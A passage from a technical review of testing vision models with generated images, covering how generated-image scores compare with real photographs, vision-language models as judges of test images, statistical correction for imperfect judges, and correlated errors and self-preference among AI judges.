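| Mean | 76.3 | 55.0 | 74.7 |

The facts and the models stayed the same, so the gap of almost 20 points between the two generated sets must come from the pictures. A study that used only Gemini 2.0 would have reported 63% for the best model, lower than the worst model's score on real pictures. A score on generated images therefore applies only to the generator version that made them, and a tester who changes the version has to repeat the comparison with photographs.

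The three models finished in the same order on all three sets. This is weak evidence that the rankings agree, since three models can be ordered in only six ways.

The mean difference of 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 is five answers out of 300. If a model's answers changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, on ten of the 100 facts, the standard error of its difference would be about three points. The experiment rules out a gap as large as the older generator's, but not a gap of several points.

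Average scores can also match because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The prompts named the region, so Gemini may have added clues such as typical clothes, which would make the questions easier. Tan and colleagues warn that generated pictures may also "flatten" cultural differences by showing a generic version of something regional, which would make the questions harder. The comparison gives only totals, so it doesn't show whether the models missed the same questions on both sets. People chose the real pictures to represent each fact as well as possible, so those aren't typical snapshots.

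The experiment also doesn't explain the 21-point loss on the older images. Gemini 2.0 may have drawn the wrong dishes, or the right ones with artefacts that caused the models to make mistakes. Three annotators checked 500 other pictures from Gemini 2.5, and a majority rejected 27 (5.4%), but the comparison includes no such check of the older pictures. People who know the regions could remove the wrong depictions from both sets. If the gap then disappeared, wrong depictions would have been the cause. If most of it remained, artefacts or an unusual style would be the more likely cause.

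### A stable score that says little

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also compares generated images with photographs, but its statistics are harder to interpret. Vision-language models rated how morally acceptable an action was in the scene shown, from 1 to 5, and the paper compares their ratings with people's. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL·E 3 generated the 8,444 scenes. Park and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 photographs with similar captions from Visual Genome, a public collection. The models' NDCG@5 (a measure of ranking quality) and the share of actions with low ratings each differed by at most 0.01 between the photographs and the generated images. Park and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking patterns don't come from the style of the generated images.

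NDCG@5 measures how well a model places the actions that people rate highest at the top of a list of five. The score can stay high even when the order is wrong. If people rate two actions 4 and 3 and a model reverses them, the usual linear version still gives 0.94. In the main experiment every model scored between 0.936 and 0.951, although the models put pairs of actions with clearly different ratings in the right order only 53% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the score hardly changes between good and bad orderings, it could easily stay the same on photographs even if the models' behaviour changed.

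The paper also reports a Kendall's $\tau$, another rank correlation, of about 0.69 for the photographs. This figure compares the models' rankings with people's on the photographs alone, so it doesn't show whether results on real and generated images agree. To compare the two kinds of image, a tester would need the same figure for the generated scenes, or the share of pairs that each model orders correctly on the photographs.

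Changing the generator affected results more than switching to photographs seemed to. A model's share of correctly ordered pairs differed by 0.4 to 5.3 points between the two generators. The best and worst results in the study are only about eight points apart, so a different generator could change the models' ranking.

### Rankings in real and generated weather

The most direct evidence on weather comes from Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*. They collected 40 segmentation models trained only on Cityscapes. They then used a ControlNet to generate street scenes from the Cityscapes label masks, adding "in fog" or another condition to the prompt. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the models' scores on these scenes and their scores on real photographs. The real photographs came from ACDC for the weather conditions and from a separate collection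 for India.

| Condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Indian streets | 0.71 | 0.93 |

These correlations should be compared with a baseline, because good models tend to do well on any images. For example, the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested on both ImageNet and ImageNet-D finished in the same order on each. Loiseau and colleagues therefore calculated how well scores on the unaltered Cityscapes photographs predict scores in real bad weather. For fog, the correlation was 0.78. Scores on SDXL's foggy images predicted scores in real fog better than that, but scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5's did not. The generated images added a lot of information for night, where their correlation with real scores was more than twice that of the unaltered photographs.

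The 40 models range from the small MobileNetV3 to the much stronger SegFormer-B5. A high correlation is easier to get across such a wide range, and it could be much weaker among the few strong models that a carmaker would choose between.

The correlation also varied widely between classes. For cars, it was between 0.61 and 0.78 in all five conditions. For walls in fog it was 0.03, and for bicycles on Indian streets it was −0.16. Loiseau and colleagues point out that bicycles are rare in the Indian photographs, which makes that figure unreliable. Even so, the correlation for the whole image isn't a reliable guide for a tester who wants to know which model finds bicycles best.

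A high correlation doesn't prove that the test reproduces the weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared results on ACDC with results on images altered by pixel formulas instead of a generator. Results on artificial fog had a correlation of only 0.349 with results on real fog. A filter that overlays pictures of frost reached 0.680, although it doesn't simulate fog. The frost filter may have ranked the models by general robustness, which is useful for choosing a model but doesn't show how fog affects it.

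In a smaller experiment, Hashemi and colleagues compared two detectors, and the one trained on day and night images did better on both real and generated night images. With only two detectors, the rankings can agree by chance half the time.

Some studies compare the images instead of the models' results, but a better FID doesn't reliably identify the better test. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that their edited snow, rain and fog had a better FID against ACDC than earlier artificial weather did, and concluded that such images could be a better substitute for real ones. Among the generated faces, however, CemiFace had a better FID than Vec2Face but ranked the models less accurately. In the experiment by Loiseau and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5's fog had a better FID than a physics-based simulator's,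 but results on the simulator's fog had a slightly higher correlation with results on real fog, at 0.82.

Ratings of realism have a similar limit, and they also depend on which images people see. Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, asked 77 people to rate the realism of artificial rain. A GAN's images scored about as well as those from the researchers' own method, but the researchers had first discarded GAN images with misplaced puddles and other faults, which an automated test would have included.

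### Looking for photographs with the same error

The search for flies on flowers used only 30 photographs per group, and the search for orange minivans used only 16. These are too few to measure how much a condition raises the error rate. If a condition raises the rate from 5% to 15%, a tester needs about 140 photographs with the condition and 140 without it for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference.

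Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, automated the search. They wanted to find pictures in which a vision-language model reports an object that isn't there. For each of 380 objects, their program adjusts the text encoding given to a fast diffusion model until the resulting picture $x$ makes this sum small:

$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{yes}\mid x)-\log\big(1-p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object}\mid x)\big)$$

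The first term falls as the model under test becomes more confident that the object is present. The second falls as a separate object detector becomes more confident that the object is absent, which steers the generator away from simply drawing it.

The generated pictures serve only as search queries. The program makes 50 for each object and uses each one to retrieve 20 similar pictures from ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. It keeps those in which the model reports the object but the detector doesn't find it, then searches for 50 more pictures like each of them to check that the error recurs. For the model PaliGemma, this produced 3,895 groups containing about 222,000 pictures in total, while queries written by a language model produced only 1,892 groups. In one group, PaliGemma reported a leopard in pictures of beads.

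The reported errors are on pictures from the web, so artefacts in the generated queries can't cause them. However, the detector decides whether the object is absent, so its mistakes can still create false failures. The group counts don't show how common the errors are in ordinary use, or what share of the generated pictures led to errors on real ones. A tester who wants to know how far to trust generated failures should report that share, including every suspected weakness that the photographs didn't confirm.

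### Why improvement after retraining is weaker evidence

Many studies show that training a model on generated images improves its results on real ones, as Baresi and colleagues did in a simulator. Shapiro and Showgan raised a segmentation model's score on real photographs by 1.39 points with generated bad weather, which closed 42% of the gap to their upper bound. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) recommends training a detector on artificial fog before real fog. As with NVIDIA's generated video, such gains show that the images are useful for training, but they don't show that the model's original failures on them were typical of its failures on photographs.

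Loiseau and colleagues compared generated images as test data and as training data. They generated unexpected objects, such as zebras and armchairs, in 23,040 street scenes, then selected the 656 most realistic. When they tested how well models notice such objects, results on the selected images had a correlation of around 0.8 with results on real photographs, and the correlation was somewhat lower for the full set. For training, the selection made no clear difference. One model's AUC for telling unexpected objects from ordinary surroundings rose from 95.6% to 97.2% with the selected images and to 97.3% with all of them. Training with objects cut out of other photographs and pasted into the street, which look obviously fake, raised it to 97.8%.

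A stricter experiment would train one copy of the model on generated images it got wrong and another on the same number it got right, with the same classes and conditions in both sets. If only the first copy improved on matching photographs, the failures on generated images would probably be related to failures on real ones. If both improved equally, the benefit would come from the extra variety, and the tester would still need photographs to find out whether the same failures occurred on real images.

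## Can a vision-language model check generated test images?

People can't look at every generated image, so some testers use a vision-language model, called a judge, to check them. If the judge accepts a bad image, the test can report a false failure. The judge may also reject good images that are among the hard cases the tester was looking for.

### Four questions about one image

A tester can ask a vision-language model whether an image is realistic, whether it belongs to the task's domain, what it shows, and whether an edit changed anything it shouldn't have. The model can answer one of these questions correctly and still miss a flaw that makes the image a bad test. Suppose an editor adds fog to a street scene and also erases a parked car. The result may look like a real photograph, it is still a street scene, and it does show fog. Only a comparison with the original reveals that the car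 is missing. Without that comparison, the label will still include a box for the car.

Conversely, a judge asked about realism might reject the schnauzers hauling a sled, although that image is valid.

### Comparing embeddings

The simplest automatic checks measure how similar two images' embeddings are, without asking a model questions about the images. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network such as CLIP computes from an image. In *VLTEST*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) altered photographs to test vision-language models and discarded any altered image whose similarity to the original was below 0.90. The correct answer had changed for 13.5% of the altered images before filtering and for 4.6% of those that passed the filter. The filter also discarded 9% of the good images. All these figures use another learned judge's verdicts as the ground truth, so they don't measure how well the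 filter agrees with people.

An embedding filter can't distinguish important differences from unimportant ones. Erasing a distant car may hardly change the embedding, while a heavy but harmless snowfall may change it a lot. Dünkel and colleagues' first CLIP filter discarded many good images that were hard to classify.

Older validity checks had a similar weakness. They used an autoencoder trained on ordinary images and rejected any image that it rebuilt poorly. Riccio and Tonella found that two such validators matched human judgments on 78% of generated images. The validators did worst on images from DeepXplore, a tool that changes the lighting or blacks out parts of a picture. They rejected nearly two-thirds of these images even though people considered them valid.

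*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines several measures of image similarity and uses active learning, in which a program chooses which images people should label. The method reached an average accuracy of 97%, but it still requires some human labelling.

### A jury for generated weather

For *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues used six programs to add fog, rain, snow and darkness to 40 clear-day driving photographs. Two of the programs, imgaug and albumentations, follow fixed rules, such as lowering the contrast for fog. The other four are image editors from OpenAI, Google (Gemini), Alibaba (Qwen) and Black Forest Labs (Flux). Three vision-language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were then given each original with its altered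 version. Each model was asked for a single yes-or-no verdict, with yes meaning both that the new condition looked real and that the rest of the scene had stayed the same.

The table gives the percentage of altered images that the judges accepted. The last column gives the percentage of all verdicts that rejected an image at least partly because its content had changed.

| Program | All three judges | GPT-4o and Claude | Gemini judge | Rejected for changed content |
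|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.8 | 99.7 | 85.0 | 4 |
| Gemini | 90.2 | 98.1 | 74.4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 85.8 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 11 |
| Flux | 62.6 | 74.8 | 38.1 | 8 |
| imgaug | 26.3 | 38.9 | 1.3 | 1 |
| albumentations | 24.2 | 35.6 | 1.3 | 13 |

For testing a detector, the last column matters more than the first, because changed content makes labels wrong. Changed content was the only reason given for two-thirds of the rejections of Qwen's images and three-quarters of the rejections of OpenAI's. In one of Qwen's foggy scenes, a black car and a white van had disappeared. Among the rule-based programs, only imgaug preserved the scene perfectly, although Ruck and colleagues write that such programs do so in general. Snow added by albumentations could overexpose a picture so badly that almost all the detail was lost.

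Agreement between the judges was only moderate. Cohen's kappa was 0.69 for Claude and GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.37 for Claude and Gemini. The two low values mostly reflect different levels of strictness. Claude accepted 76% of the altered images and Gemini 44%. With rates that far apart, kappa can't exceed 0.40, even if Claude accepts every image that Gemini accepts. All three judges accepted 40% of the images, so the other two both accepted about 90% of the images that Gemini accepted. A tester who required all three to accept an image would get almost the same result by using Gemini alone.

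This also explains why the four image editors ranked in the same order whichever judges were used. Ruck and colleagues trust these rankings more than the scores, which is reasonable because the scores depend heavily on the choice of judge. But no people rated the images, so the experiment can't show which judge is strict enough, or whether people would rank the editors in the same order.

The Gemini judge accepted 99.4% of real bad-weather photographs, the highest share of the three judges. Ruck and colleagues suggest that it rejected so many altered images because it detects artefacts that the others miss. However, the judges were told that the altered images were augmentations and had to check whether the rest of the scene had stayed the same, while for real photographs they only had to decide whether the weather or darkness looked realistic. Asking the same realism question about both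 sets, without saying which images were real, would show how much of the difference in acceptance rates comes from the images themselves.

A high acceptance rate may also reflect exaggerated weather. The jury accepted 91.7% of the real snow photographs and 92.5% of Qwen's snow images. Real snow can be light or patchy, while an editor told to add snow may add a lot of it.

Ruck and colleagues also measured how close the altered images were to real photographs in bad weather. For condition $k$, such as night, the score is

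$$d_{\text{rel}}(x)=d_k(x)-d_0(x)$$

Here $d_k$ is the distance between the embedding of image $x$ and the average embedding of real photographs in that condition, adjusted for how much those photographs vary. $d_0$ is the same measure for all four conditions together. A low score means the image resembles its condition. Some of Flux's night images were almost completely black, and all three judges rejected them, but they scored between 92 and 142. Night scenes with lit street lamps and visible cars, which all three judges accepted, scored between 337 and 406. Ruck and colleagues picked these examples because the two methods disagreed, so they aren't typical, but they show that an embedding filter can give a better score to an image too dark for a driving system to detect anything.

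### Checking a single fact

A vision-language model can be much more accurate when it checks a single fact about an image. In *VisionFoundry*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated images for training vision-language models and paired each image with a question and its intended answer. They turned each question and answer into a statement, such as "The red cube is to the left of the blue sphere", and asked Gemini 3 Pro whether the image matched it. They then checked 140 of the images by hand.

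| | Image was correct | Image was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted it | 99 | 1 |
| Judge rejected it | 10 | 30 |

The judge accepted 99 of 109 good images, a sensitivity of 0.91, and rejected 30 of 31 bad images, a specificity of 0.97. The one bad image it accepted showed a sailboat pointing right instead of left.

Judges do far worse when an object has lost a part it normally has. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, removed such parts from 118 pictures, for example the drain hole from a drinking fountain, and people discarded the failed edits. Ten vision-language models then had to judge whether the part was visible. They were right on 93% to 98% of the original pictures but on only 44% to 75% of the edited ones. Telling the models that an object detector had not found the part helped most of them, but the best result was still only 82%. The pictures were hand-picked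 to show this weakness, so the rates don't apply to ordinary edits. But LANCE produced this kind of fault when it removed the space bar from a photograph labelled "space bar".

Showing the judge the original image may not help. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models were given a picture of an animal beside a copy with an extra leg and asked whether the two animals had the same number of legs. They did no better than guessing.

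*VETO* (2026), a study of protecting pictures against AI editing, compared a judge with people on a much larger set of 9,000 edited images. People were asked to count an edit as successful only if it followed the instruction, made no substantial unrequested changes and had no major visual defects. On pictures protected by the study's own method, people's and the judge's success rates differed by at most one percentage point for the editor FLUX.2, and by more for the other editor, Fibo-Edit. Similar rates are weak evidence of agreement, because people and the judge may have accepted different images.

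### Agreement with people on generated test inputs

*DEEPNAQQAL* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for image classifiers. It compares vision-language models with its own validator at judging whether images that had caused classifiers to make mistakes were valid. The validator is an image classifier retrained on people's answers to the same question. The vision-language models received only a written definition of validity, because they did worse when given labelled examples and tended to repeat the examples' labels whatever the new image showed.

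The table gives the percentage of images on which each validator agreed with people. The ImageNet images were all supposed to show pizzas. The last column covers only those from Sinvad, the tool that alters latent vectors. For that column, the researchers trained their validator on Sinvad's images alone.

| Validator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet, all tools | ImageNet, Sinvad only |
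|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on people's answers | 98.0 | 85.9 | 96.1 | 86.3 |
| Reconstruction error (SelfOracle) | 83.4 | 75.9 | 93.9 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2 | 75.2 | 92.2 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.7 | 68.2 | 89.6 | 48.6 |
| LLaVA | 66.7 | 61.0 | 86.7 | 79.9 |

GPT-5.1's 92.2% on ImageNet is less impressive than it looks, because two of the four tools had produced only valid ImageNet images, and a judge that accepted everything would have been right about all of those. On Sinvad's images, GPT-5.1 agreed with people 68% of the time and GPT-4o less than half the time. The Sinvad results are less precise, since each run tested at most 36 images. Sinvad is the closest of these tools to the ones used with diffusion models, because diffusion-based searches also alter latent vectors, but none of the images came from a diffusion model.

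Like Riccio and Tonella, the researchers left out images on which two people disagreed. All the validators would probably have done worse on those images.

A few hundred human labels therefore helped more than a stronger general model did. However, the labels are specific to a task, so a tester has to collect new ones for each domain.

### Fixing the answer before showing the output

VLTest, the tool from the study by Duan and colleagues, tests models that answer questions about images. It alters the image, rewords the question, or both. The altered images come from VQGAN, a GAN-based generator that stores a picture as a grid of codes. If the tested model's answer no longer matches the original correct answer, either the model has failed or the alteration has changed the correct answer.

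Llama 4 Maverick acts as the judge and separates these cases in two stages. It first receives the original image and question with the correct answer, and the altered version, and checks whether that answer still holds. It doesn't yet have the tested model's output, so a plausible wrong answer can't influence it. The judge then receives the output and checks whether it is correct, allowing for synonyms. VLTest confirms a failure only if the original answer still holds and the output is wrong.

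In one test, VLTest changed the shading of some brown donuts and reworded the question about their colour. The tested model answered "yellow". If the edit had turned the donuts yellow, the first stage should have rejected the test.

Duan and colleagues applied this procedure to 148,314 suspicious answers. The judge confirmed 81.7% of them as failures. It rejected 14.8% because the correct answer had changed and 1.4% because the output was correct but worded differently. In the remaining 2.1%, the input was invalid or the judge couldn't decide.

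Nine graduate students then labelled samples of these results, also deciding on the expected answer before seeing the output. They agreed with 89% to 94% of the confirmed failures, depending on the task, and with 85% to 95% of the rejections. Even so, the judge missed many false failures. Assuming people would agree with 92% of all the confirmed failures and 90% of all the rejections, about 23% of the suspicious answers weren't real failures, and the judge rejected only about seven in ten of those. The estimate is rough because the students checked rejections only for tests that had altered both the image and the question.

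The judge's decisions were sometimes inconsistent. In 2.8% of the tests that altered both, it labelled the original answer as still correct for an input with only one of the alterations, but then marked the tested model wrong for giving that answer. Duan and colleagues also warn that showing the judge the original answer may bias it towards keeping that answer. The errors that the students found included missed changes.

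### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge's acceptance rate is a biased estimate of how many images are good, because the judge rejects some good images and accepts some bad ones. If the tester knows how often each mistake occurs, they can correct for both. Let $\theta$ be the true share of good images, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The share of images that the judge accepts is

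$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term covers the good images that it accepts and the second the bad ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for $\theta$:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

The true share of valid images can be estimated as (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the corrected figure with a confidence interval, because the accepted share is biased.

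The automatic road check used by Baresi and colleagues can serve as an example. It had a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.87, and it accepted 52% of the images from instruction editing. The correction gives

$$\theta=\frac{0.52+0.87-1}{0.75+0.87-1}=\frac{0.39}{0.62}\approx 0.63$$

The road was therefore probably intact in about 63% of the images, more than the 52% that the check accepted. The sensitivity comes from 64 images and the specificity from only 23, so the estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 49% to 76%.

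A tester who uses only the accepted images also needs to know how many of them are bad. Of 1,000 images, about 629 would be good and 371 bad. The check would accept 472 of the good ones and 48 of the bad ones, so about 9% of the accepted images would show a wrong road. The correction gives a better estimate of this share, but it can't identify which accepted images are bad.

### When the correction breaks down

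If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge accepts good and bad images at the same rate. The denominator, $J$, is then zero, and the acceptance rate contains no information about $\theta$. When the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in the measured rates cause large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows as $1/J^2$. Halving $J$ therefore roughly doubles the margin of error.

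The formula can also give impossible results. With the road check's figures, an acceptance rate below 13% would give a negative share of good images, and a rate of 80% would give 108%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a judge of text, sets negative results to zero. But an impossible result may mean that the measured sensitivity or specificity doesn't fit the new data.

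In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that monitored conversations with a transaction agent flagged none of the 23 defects that people had confirmed in one batch. When a judge flags nothing, the correction can't recover any defects, however low the assumed sensitivity is.

The formula assumes the same sensitivity and specificity for every image, which is the most serious problem for image tests. The judges caught 97% of the bad images in *VisionFoundry* but between 44% and 75% in *MissingBench-Verified*, because the faults were of different kinds. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that using the same rates for everything being compared can reverse the result.

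Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.97 on the images used to measure them, and the tester applies these rates to two new generators. Generator A produces 80% good images, and its faults are the kind the judge detects. Generator B produces 70% good images, but its faults are missing parts, and the judge detects only half of them.

| | True share of good images | Share the judge accepts | Corrected share |
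|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 80% | 73% | 80% |
| Generator B | 70% | 79% | 86% |

The correction is exact for A but makes B look better than A, although B is worse. To prevent this, the tester needs a separate set of human-labelled images for each generator and, ideally, for each condition. Each set must include images that the judge rejected, because the tester can't estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity from accepted images alone. If the tester plans to count only failures, people should label images that the model under test got wrong, since the judge may make different mistakes on those images, especially if it shares weaknesses with that model.

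## What can be concluded when learned models make, judge and take the same test?

When the judge makes the same mistake on an image as the model under test, their answers agree and the test records a pass. People who check only the reported failures will never see that image. This is a form of circularity, which weakens a test when its generator, judge and model under test share data, components or errors. Circularity mostly hides failures, so a failure that a person has confirmed is still good evidence, but a test that reports no failures may mean very little.

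### How a shared mistake disappears

Suppose the model and the judge each answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 generated images, such as whether a pedestrian is visible, and the test reports a failure whenever they disagree. Each gets 100 images wrong. If their errors are independent, the judge is also wrong on 10 of the 100 images that the model gets wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, the model and the judge agree when both are wrong, so the test counts those 10 images as passes. The second column of figures shows what happens if the judge is instead wrong on 60 of the 100 images that the model gets wrong.

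| | Independent errors | Judge shares 60% of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong (recorded as a pass) | 10 | 60 |
| Only the model wrong (true failure) | 90 | 40 |
| Only the judge wrong (false failure) | 90 | 40 |
| Reported failures | 180 (18%) | 80 (8%) |

The judge detects nine of every ten true failures in the first case and four of every ten in the second. Half of the reported failures are false in both cases, so checking them does not reveal that the judge misses more in the second. The fall in the reported failure rate from 18% to 8% could be mistaken for an improvement in the model, although its true failure rate is unchanged.

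If $e$ and $j$ are the error rates of the model and the judge, and $c$ is the share of images that both get wrong, the test reports a failure on a share

$$e+j-2c$$

of the images and exposes a share $1-c/e$ of the model's errors. This can reverse a comparison. Let model A err on 10% of the images, independently of the judge, and let model B err on 15% but share 60% of its errors with the judge. The test reports failures on 18% of the images for A and 7% for B. After people remove all the false failures, A still has 90 and B only 60, although B is the worse model.

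### Where the dependence comes from

CLIP supplies the text encoder of early Stable Diffusion versions, screens LANCE's edits, and helped select the images for ImageNet-D. It is also one of the models tested on LANCE's images and on ImageNet-D. Such overlap can bias a result in either direction. For ImageNet-D, the shared text encoder may have raised CLIP's accuracy on the image pool before selection, while the selection lowered the accuracy of the CLIP versions used for it.

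The effect on related models is harder to predict. Three CLIP versions that Zhang and colleagues did not use for the selection scored about 22% on ImageNet-D, while seven ImageNet classifiers scored only 8% to 13%. CLIP also did better on ObjectNet's real photographs, so its general strength on unusual images may hide some of the harm the selection caused. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, turned Stable Diffusion 1.4 into a classifier. It adds noise to a picture, denoises it with each class name in turn, and picks the name that gives the smallest error. In some settings this classifier could link properties to the right objects, such as which of two shapes is red, and CLIP could not, even though the two models contain the same text encoder.

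Models that share no components can still make the same mistake if they share training data. Suppose captions on the web often mislabel agaves as cacti. A generator asked for a cactus may draw an agave, the judge may accept the picture, and the classifier may answer "cactus". Because all three agree, the test counts the wrong answer as correct.

A generator also can't produce tests of things it never learned to draw. Stable Diffusion drew nearly all of its plates empty, so a test built from plain prompts reveals little about how a model handles plates with food on them. Checking the images one by one won't reveal this gap, because each of them may be correct.

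Finally, a judge may make the same mistakes as the tested model simply because the same pictures are hard for both. The tested model can also affect which images are used to test it. The genetic search drops every seed that the classifier gets wrong, so if a classifier labels every ladle a spatula, the search discards all the ladles at the start and never reports the classifier's most obvious error.

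### Programs written separately that failed together

Software engineers had hoped to avoid shared mistakes by having several teams write the same program independently and taking a vote among their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, for an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all of them ran on the same million random inputs.

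If program $i$ fails on a share $p_i$ of the inputs and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the $N$ programs fail on the same input is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\prod_{k\neq i}(1-p_k)$$

The terms after the 1 are the chances that no program fails and that exactly one does. For the 27 programs, this gives about 127 shared failures in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 shared failures. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Yet 23 of the programs were each right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

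The students had been told not to discuss the project, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all appeared in programs from both universities. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Some parts of the problem were evidently harder to get right. Knight and Leveson also objected to the common practice of running two versions of a program on many inputs and assuming that the output was correct whenever they agreed. A test that compares a classifier with a learned judge relies on the same assumption. Supporters of the voting method criticized the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

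Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected. Many of the pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs came from different vendors' tools or were written in different languages. A frequent cause was that many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

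Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, though the worst groups failed on 419 inputs. Voting removed the large errors of individual programs but not the error that most of a group shared.

### How often current models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors among language models. On one public leaderboard with 71 models and four possible answers per question, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33%. (The 60% in the example above is a different quantity, the share of the model's errors on which the judge also errs.) Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, and the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong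 answers matched.

That last result needs some caution, because if the leaderboard's own answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and all be marked wrong. Such cases make up a growing share of the errors as models improve. Still, Kim and colleagues showed that when one model's answers served as the answer key, that model overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, as it did with model B in the example. It also underrated more accurate ones.

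*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of two models with a statistic related to Cohen's kappa. The statistic compares how often the models choose the same answer with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would be expected to. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with a key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. For all nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to receive higher marks, even after adjustment for accuracy.

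These two studies used text. For models that answer questions about images, Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 models from eight families, meaning groups that share a design and training methods. On one benchmark, the correlation between two models' accuracy on individual questions averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. By a standard formula, $n$ votes with an average correlation $r$ are worth about

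$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Three judges from one family would therefore be worth 1.3 independent judges, and three from different families 1.5. Part of the correlation arises because some questions are hard or unclear for everyone, but a search for failures looks for hard images on purpose.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) points to one possible reason. It blurs part of an image to measure how much a model's answer depends on the image. Different models tended to be insensitive to the same images, and pairs of models made errors together most often when both were insensitive. The overlap was again somewhat larger within model families.

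The most useful figures for judges come from *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026), which used GPT-5.2 to decide whether models had described visual puzzles correctly. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions and, in a check, with Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from a different company, on 97.4%. GPT-5.2 therefore disagreed with people on about 75 descriptions but with Claude on only about 27, so Claude must have agreed with GPT-5.2 against people on at least 48 of the 75, or 64%. The people may have been wrong in some of these cases. Both judges also used the same reference descriptions, which GPT-5.2 had drafted and people had corrected, so a flaw left in a reference could have misled both. Even so, an overlap about as large as the example assumes does occur between current judges from different companies.

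Nearly all models share some visual errors. *Vision Language Models are Biased* used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to make pictures of animals with an unusual number of legs, and OpenAI's GPT-4o to make altered logos. The models tested did no better on pictures from their own company. All of them were right on every unaltered picture but averaged 17% accuracy on the altered ones, mostly because they gave the number for the normal version. If a generator gave a dog a fifth leg by mistake, a judge from another company would probably miss it too.

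### Do judges favour their own family?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than its quality justifies. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models write captions for 4,500 images and then score all the captions. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each writer was, they found that every model rated its own captions more favourably than the judges did on average. Models in the LLaVA family also tended to favour one another's captions, perhaps because they share components and training examples. The adjusted scores are in standard deviations, so they don't show how many points the preference adds.

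Other results are mixed. *CAREBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards answers from their own family. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, the models that judged the weather images came from the same companies as the models that edited them, but the Gemini judge preferred Qwen's images to Google's.

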